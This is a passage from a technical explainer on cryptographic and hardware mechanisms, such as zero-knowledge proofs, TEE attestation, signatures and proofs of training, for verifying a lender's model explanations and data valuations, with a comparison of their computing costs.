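| | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's retrainings, $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | 400 | 4 times |
| Retrainings the checker asks of the lender, $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |

The checker needs the same number of retrainings for a thousand training examples as for a billion, although each retraining takes longer on a larger dataset. Checking the explanations for many applicants at once adds relatively little work, because the checker can use the same retrained models for all of them.

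The checker needs the lender's full training data, so the protocol suits regulators rather than applicants. Retraining must also produce the same model each time, but graphics chips can introduce small differences. Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs when exact matches aren't possible. Their results are theoretical, and they have not tested the protocol on real models.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers the scores as a whole rather than each one individually. When each example is included half the time, changing the scores raises the error by the sum of the squared changes. Halving the banks' scores changed them by 2 and 1, so it raised the error by 2² + 1² = 5. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the protocol may miss a change of 0.22 to a single score, because 0.22² is just under 0.05.

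That is a lot when there are 10,000 training examples. The squares of the true scores can't add up to more than 1, so a typical score is at most about 0.01. A lender might therefore be able to move an unimportant customer to the top of its list, or remove the most influential one. To guarantee catching changes larger than 0.01, the checker would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, which makes $1/\varepsilon^2$ 100 million. So the protocol is better suited to checking payments to a few large data sellers than explanations that name individual customers.

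Karchmer and colleagues' protocol checks the quality of the lender's result rather than requiring a cryptographic proof of its calculation. They explain that such a proof would take more computing and would show only that the lender followed the right steps with whatever inputs it used. If the lender had retrained its model on badly chosen selections of data, the proof would be valid but the scores could still be poor.

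### ZK-Value

*ZK-Value*, from May 2026, uses cryptography. Its main example is a group of hospitals that sell patient data to a drug company for $1 million through a marketplace, whose operator divides the money according to how useful each hospital's data are. If the operator secretly moved 5% of the total from a small rural hospital to a large client, nobody could check, because privacy rules stop the hospitals from seeing one another's patient records.

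In ZK-Value, each hospital commits to its data, and the buyer commits to a set of test cases. The operator calculates the scores and publishes one proof that they follow from the committed data. Each hospital sees only its own scores.

To make the proof practical, the system sorts records into buckets instead of retraining models. Similar records usually land in the same bucket. A training record gains credit when it shares a bucket with a test case that has the same outcome, and loses credit when the outcomes differ.

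Suppose a test case shares its bucket with two training records, one with the same outcome and one with a different outcome. The value of a set of records is the share whose outcome matches the test case's, so the matching record alone is worth 1, the other alone 0, and both together 0.5. If the matching record is added first, it adds 1 and the other subtracts 0.5. If it is added second, it adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives their Shapley values, 0.75 for the matching record and −0.25 for the other. A formula gives these values directly from the numbers of matching and non-matching records, so the operator only has to prove that it counted correctly.

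The proof for a credit-card dataset with 10,000 records took 23 seconds to make and less than a second to check. The slowest of the 12 datasets, a collection of 50,000 images, took 38 minutes.

When the team gave some training records the wrong outcome, ZK-Value's scores also identified them almost as well as a slower standard method did, and sometimes better. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ZK-Value was never more than 0.033 behind. The paper reports the same maximum gap for records with random noise added, but its results show a gap of 0.076 on one dataset.

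ZK-Value's drawback for a loan explanation is that it does not use the lender's model. If our applicant were the only test case, the scores would identify past customers who resembled her and had the same outcome. Those customers might be very different from the ones who influenced the model that refused her.

### Proofs of training

To connect a model to its training data, a lender can prove how it trained the model. It commits to the training data $D$, a random seed $u$ and the finished model $f$, and proves that

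$$f = T(D, u)$$

where $T$ is a public training program. ZKBoost and zkLLMPoT produce zero-knowledge proofs of this kind, though proving a whole training run takes far more work than proving one prediction.

With such a proof, an auditor can trace the explanation to the model and the model to the data by checking that the commitments match at each step. The proof would also expose some models trained to give innocent-looking explanations. If the lender had added a penalty for explanations that mention postcode, the penalty would have to appear in $T$, where anyone could read it.

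The lender could still pick a convenient training seed, unless someone else contributed to it, as with LIME's variations. It could also add or remove training records to get an effect similar to that of the hidden penalty, and the proof would not reveal the change.

A TEE can provide similar evidence with less computing. Allen and colleagues describe four hospitals that want to train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. In *federated learning*, a common approach, each hospital trains on its own data and sends only updates to the shared model. But the updates don't show whether a hospital used real data or did the training properly. If the hospitals instead send encrypted records to a TEE, the TEE can train the model and attest to who contributed data and how the training worked.

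Patients could also contribute their own records. If they sent ordinary files, a company couldn't tell whether someone had edited or invented them. With an oracle, each patient could prove that a record came from their hospital's website, and could check the TEE's attestation before sending anything. The evidence would then cover the data's path from the website to the finished model.

A lender could do the same with records from banks and credit bureaus, but its training data might still have gaps that no signature would reveal. If its loan officers had refused everyone from a certain postcode for years, it would have no records of people there repaying their loans. Even if every record were genuine and the lender could prove that it had used them all, the model could not have learned that those people were good customers.

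## What the mechanisms cost

Suppose our lender refuses 10,000 people a day and sends each an explanation. Signing the explanations takes a few seconds of computing. Proving them in zero knowledge would keep about eight large servers busy all day. Hardware attestation falls between the two, much closer to signing. The measurements behind these figures cover different tasks on different machines, and most come from small models.

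### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

Hashing a short record takes almost no time. In *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a system for proving a language model's output, 14 short hashes take about 12 microseconds. Checking that a record belongs to a day's log of 10,000 entries also takes 14 hashes. At that speed, an auditor could check all of the day's records in about an eighth of a second.

Larger models take longer to hash because the computer has to read every weight. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. That delay hardly matters for a daily check, but they want companies to check a model before every use if possible, because an insider could alter it after the last check. They mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models.

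Their software does the hashing on a graphics chip (GPU). Common hash functions process a file in order because each step needs the result of the one before, but a Merkle tree lets the GPU hash thousands of pieces at the same time. This made checking up to 269 times as fast for models and 180 times as fast for datasets. Our lender's scoring formula has only three numbers, so it doesn't need the speedup.

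The cost of a blockchain depends mainly on how often the lender writes to it. If each entry cost 50 cents, recording 10,000 hashes separately each day would cost $5,000, while recording one Merkle root for all of them would cost 50 cents. But the lender could still change a record until it published the root that evening, unless the applicant already had a signed copy.

### Attestations

Duddu and colleagues timed Laminator on six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights. The hardware attestation took 23 to 32 milliseconds, with no clear link to model size. Attestation and hashing together added 29 to 127 milliseconds to each prediction, an overhead of 36% to 3,956%. The researchers report 39% to 3,955%, but for two of the larger models they divided by a smaller model's running time.

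The highest figure comes from the smallest model, which takes only 0.75 milliseconds to load its input, make a prediction and store the result. A LIME explanation with 300 variations needs 301 predictions, and one attestation could cover them all. At 0.15 milliseconds each, the predictions would take 45 milliseconds, and the attestation and hashing would add about 65% to that time. Fitting LIME's linear model also takes time, so the true percentage would be lower.

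Laminator also tests a faster method. When the program starts, it creates a signing key inside the TEE and gets one hardware attestation for that key. It then signs each result with that key, which takes 0.2 to 5 milliseconds. The paper's table lists the total overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but these numbers are ratios, so the real range is 17% to 117%.

Attestation matters even less for long jobs. One of the film-review models took 59 hours to train, and Laminator added 0.12 seconds.

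EVOLVE, which monitors the program while it runs, has a different kind of overhead. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Each check on a write to memory takes about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that write often and calculate little in between. In the worst case, requests took 3.73 times as long, but no model needed more than 1.9 extra milliseconds. Building the software took 15–18% longer, a delay the lender would face once per version.

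Their paper lists 0.02 milliseconds for producing the attestation, less than a thousandth of Laminator's figure. But the 0.02 milliseconds appears to cover only the processor's internal report, which a separate program then has to turn into a signature that outsiders can check. Laminator's figure includes that step.

### Running a large model in a TEE

Both teams compared their systems with software already running in a TEE, so their figures leave out the slowdown from the TEE itself. For large language models, that slowdown depends heavily on the set-up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without protection on Nvidia's B200 chips. With protection, a model with 229 billion weights handled about 1.5% less work on four chips and 3% less on eight. With unsuitable software settings, the loss was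 30–40%.

Much of that loss comes from encrypting the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. A test program that sent about 181 separate commands per step ran 2.4 times slower with protection on. When the program bundled them into one, it ran only 4% slower. Training on eight chips lost 10–13%, because the chips exchange a lot of data and have to encrypt it all.

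Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. They note that Nvidia has reported similarly low figures, but Nvidia sells the chips, so an independent test would be useful.

The older H100 did worse in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Protection made users wait about 21% longer for replies from a model with 7 billion weights, and 27–30% longer for one with 30 billion. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on the H200 shrank as the chip handled longer requests and more of them at once. The attestation software in that test did not slow the model's replies further, so the delay came from the TEE itself.

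### Zero-knowledge proofs

Yadav and colleagues' ExpProof took 1.17 minutes to prove a LIME explanation and 0.11 seconds to check the proof, which was 10.4 kilobytes. A BorderLIME explanation took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check, with a proof of 18.3 kilobytes. This suits refusal letters, because the lender generates the proof and the applicant only has to check it. However, these times are for small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, on a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

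Proofs about larger models can also be quick to check. NanoZK's proofs for a 12-layer language model take about 22 milliseconds to check one after another, or 2 milliseconds in parallel.

Proofs of training seem to take far more computing time. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, proving the training of a logistic regression takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. They cite *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a 2023 paper by Sanjam Garg and others. Duddu and colleagues cite the same paper for a more encouraging figure of 72 seconds to train once on 262,144 records, each with 1,024 features, and prove the training.

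The ratio is large partly because logistic regression trains very quickly. If our lender's model took 10 seconds to train, a proof that took 4,200 times as long would finish in less than 12 hours. The lender would need one such proof for each new model, not one for each letter.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one step of further training on a language model took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on how many weights the training could change. At that rate, the lender would need between 47 and 87 hours to prove 10,000 steps one after another. A laptop could check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in 0.18 seconds.

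### The measurements side by side

A dash marks a missing figure.

| Task | Model | Added time | Time to check | Size of evidence | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash a model | 1.6 billion weights | Up to 26 s | About the same, since the checker hashes it again | One hash | Ordinary processor |
| Attest a prediction (Laminator) | 12,290 to 14.7 million weights | 29–127 ms | – | – | Intel SGX |
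| Sign a prediction in software (Laminator) | Same | 0.9–102 ms | – | – | Intel SGX |
| Monitor a prediction (EVOLVE) | Up to 29 MB | Up to 1.9 ms | – | – | Intel TDX |
| Prove a LIME explanation (ExpProof) | Two layers of 16 units | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB | 64 processors, 256 GB |
| Prove a BorderLIME explanation (ExpProof) | Same | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB | Same |
| Prove training | Logistic regression | 518–4,200 times the training time | – | – | – |
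| Prove further training | Language model | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 0.18 s for the final proof | 4.1 MB | Laptop for the check |
| Run a model in a TEE | 229 billion weights | 1.5–3% less work done | – | – | Four or eight Nvidia B200s |
| Run a model in a TEE | 7 and 30 billion weights | 21–30% longer wait | – | – | One Nvidia H100 |

Duddu and colleagues say that checking an attestation only involves checking certificates and doesn't depend on the model's size, but they don't report how long it takes.

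### Ten thousand explanations a day

Here is what these figures would mean for our lender, using Laminator's smallest model, which is the closest in size to a simple credit model:

| Method | Extra computing per day | Proofs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sign 10,000 predictions in software | 9 seconds | – |
| Attest 10,000 predictions in hardware | 5 minutes | – |
| Prove 10,000 LIME explanations | 195 server-hours | 104 MB |
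| Prove 10,000 BorderLIME explanations | 808 server-hours | 183 MB |

The lender would need just over eight servers running all day for LIME, and 34 for BorderLIME. If a server cost $3 an hour, the computing would cost about 6 cents per letter for LIME and 24 cents for BorderLIME. A regulator could check the whole day's LIME proofs in about 18 minutes. So for a small model, computing time is a weak reason not to prove explanations.

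The rows are not directly comparable, because Laminator's figures cover one prediction each, while ExpProof's cover 301 predictions and the fitting of a linear model. Divided by 301, ExpProof's time is about 0.23 seconds per prediction, only about eight times Laminator's 0.03. But this understates the hardware's advantage, since one attestation could cover a whole explanation. For SHAP, the program would also have to hash the reference data. Laminator took about 6 milliseconds to hash a 2-megabyte dataset, which would add a minute a day if the lender repeated it for every letter. Attesting 10,000 full explanations might therefore add six minutes instead of five, though Laminator did not test this.

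The nine-second and five-minute figures apply only if the lender already runs its software in a TEE and the applicant trusts Intel. ExpProof runs on any server and doesn't require the applicant to trust a chip maker. Its team made no special effort to use the 64 processors in parallel, so one server might be able to make several proofs at a time.

The lender could avoid most of this computation by making proofs only for applicants who ask. If one applicant in 100 asked, a single server could make the day's 100 LIME proofs in about two hours. A signed record sent with every letter would commit the lender to its inputs in the meantime.

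### Costs other than time

ExpProof's largest drawback may be its loss of accuracy. To suit the proof software, Yadav and colleagues rounded their models' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. If that means one percentage point, a lender would make about 100 more mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. Those mistakes matter more than the expense of eight servers to the people affected, and probably to the lender too. A different model or finer rounding might reduce the loss.

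The explanations are simpler too. ExpProof used 300 variations of each record, compared with 5,000 in a timing example from Ribeiro and colleagues. If proving time grew in proportion, 5,000 variations would take about 19 minutes per letter, and the lender would need 135 servers. Leaving out LIME's distance weights, as the ExpProof team recommends, seems a more reasonable simplification, since it made little difference to faithfulness.

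A lender that signs its records must protect its secret key for years and keep the old public keys available for as long as applicants can complain. With Laminator's lower-overhead method, anyone who extracted the program's key could sign false results for as long as auditors accepted that key. Sentry copies the signing key into the GPU's memory, so the lender must protect it there too. With zero-knowledge proofs, the lender must also keep the random values used in its commitments.

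Signed records also give the lender a reason to keep personal data, because an auditor who reruns SHAP needs both the applicant's record and the reference data about other people. Suppose each explanation uses 100 of 10,000 past applications, and 50 of those 10,000 are later deleted. About 40% of the explanations will have used at least one deleted record, so nobody can repeat them exactly. An attestation or proof made at the time of the decision would still be valid. The lender can therefore pay for more computing now or keep more personal data.

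A lender that uses hardware attestation depends on its chip makers. All the GPU measurements above used Nvidia chips with Intel processors. If someone finds a way to forge Intel's attestations, the lender can't quickly switch to another maker. EVOLVE's design should make switching easier because it uses only features that Intel, AMD and Arm all provide, but the team has built it only for Intel. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on chip makers, though an auditor who checks an old proof will still need a compatible version of the software.

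TEEs also make it harder for engineers to diagnose performance problems. Asad and Grunseid point out that Nvidia's protected mode turns off the tools that show what a GPU is doing and how long each operation takes, because an attacker could use the same information to learn secrets. A lender whose explanation software slowed down would have fewer ways to find out why.

### Which costs are falling

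The drop in performance loss from 21–30% on the H100 to 1–3% on the B200 suggests that protection now slows large models less, though the two tests used different models and software, and the first measured waiting times while the second measured the amount of work done. Asad and Grunseid also show that settings alone can reduce the loss from over 30% to under 1% on the same chip, so some of the improvement probably comes from better software.

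The best evidence that zero-knowledge proofs are getting faster comes from researchers who switched to computations that are easier to prove. *ZK-Value* reports proving times 12.6 to 68.1 times shorter than those of earlier designs for valuing training data. Much of the speedup comes from grouping data into buckets, so that the system doesn't have to prove the distance between every training record and every test case.

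Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, do something similar for training. Earlier methods prove every step, so longer training needs a longer proof. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the finished weights $w$ are close to the best possible weights $w^*$. They use the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which measures how steeply the training error still changes around $w$ and is zero at the best weights. If training includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights, as it often does, then

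$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\lambda}$$

For example, a model might have one weight, a training error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}w^2$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. The gradient is $1.5w - 3$, so the best weight is 2. If the lender reports 2.1, the gradient is 0.15 and, by the formula, the best weight is at most 0.3 away. The actual distance is 0.1. The lender can prove this bound without knowing the best weight or proving how it found 2.1.

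This made the circuit up to 246 times smaller when written in yes-or-no operations, but only up to 5 times smaller in additions and multiplications, which ExpProof's circuits use. These figures are for circuit size, so the time saved could differ. The method also limits what a lender can gain by picking a convenient training seed. By trying 1,000 seeds, Tan and colleagues could reverse up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions, and a proof of every training step would not have exposed this. But their method works only when training has a mathematically best solution of the right kind. They tested it on logistic regression and support vector machines, both simple types of model, so it could suit many credit scorecards but not most neural networks.

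ExpProof's measurements seem to be the only ones so far for LIME explanations, so there is no trend to judge. At ExpProof's speed, a SHAP explanation with 30,000 predictions would take about two hours to prove, and proving 10,000 a day would require around 800 servers. Proving would have to become about 100 times faster for a SHAP proof to take as little time as a LIME proof does now.
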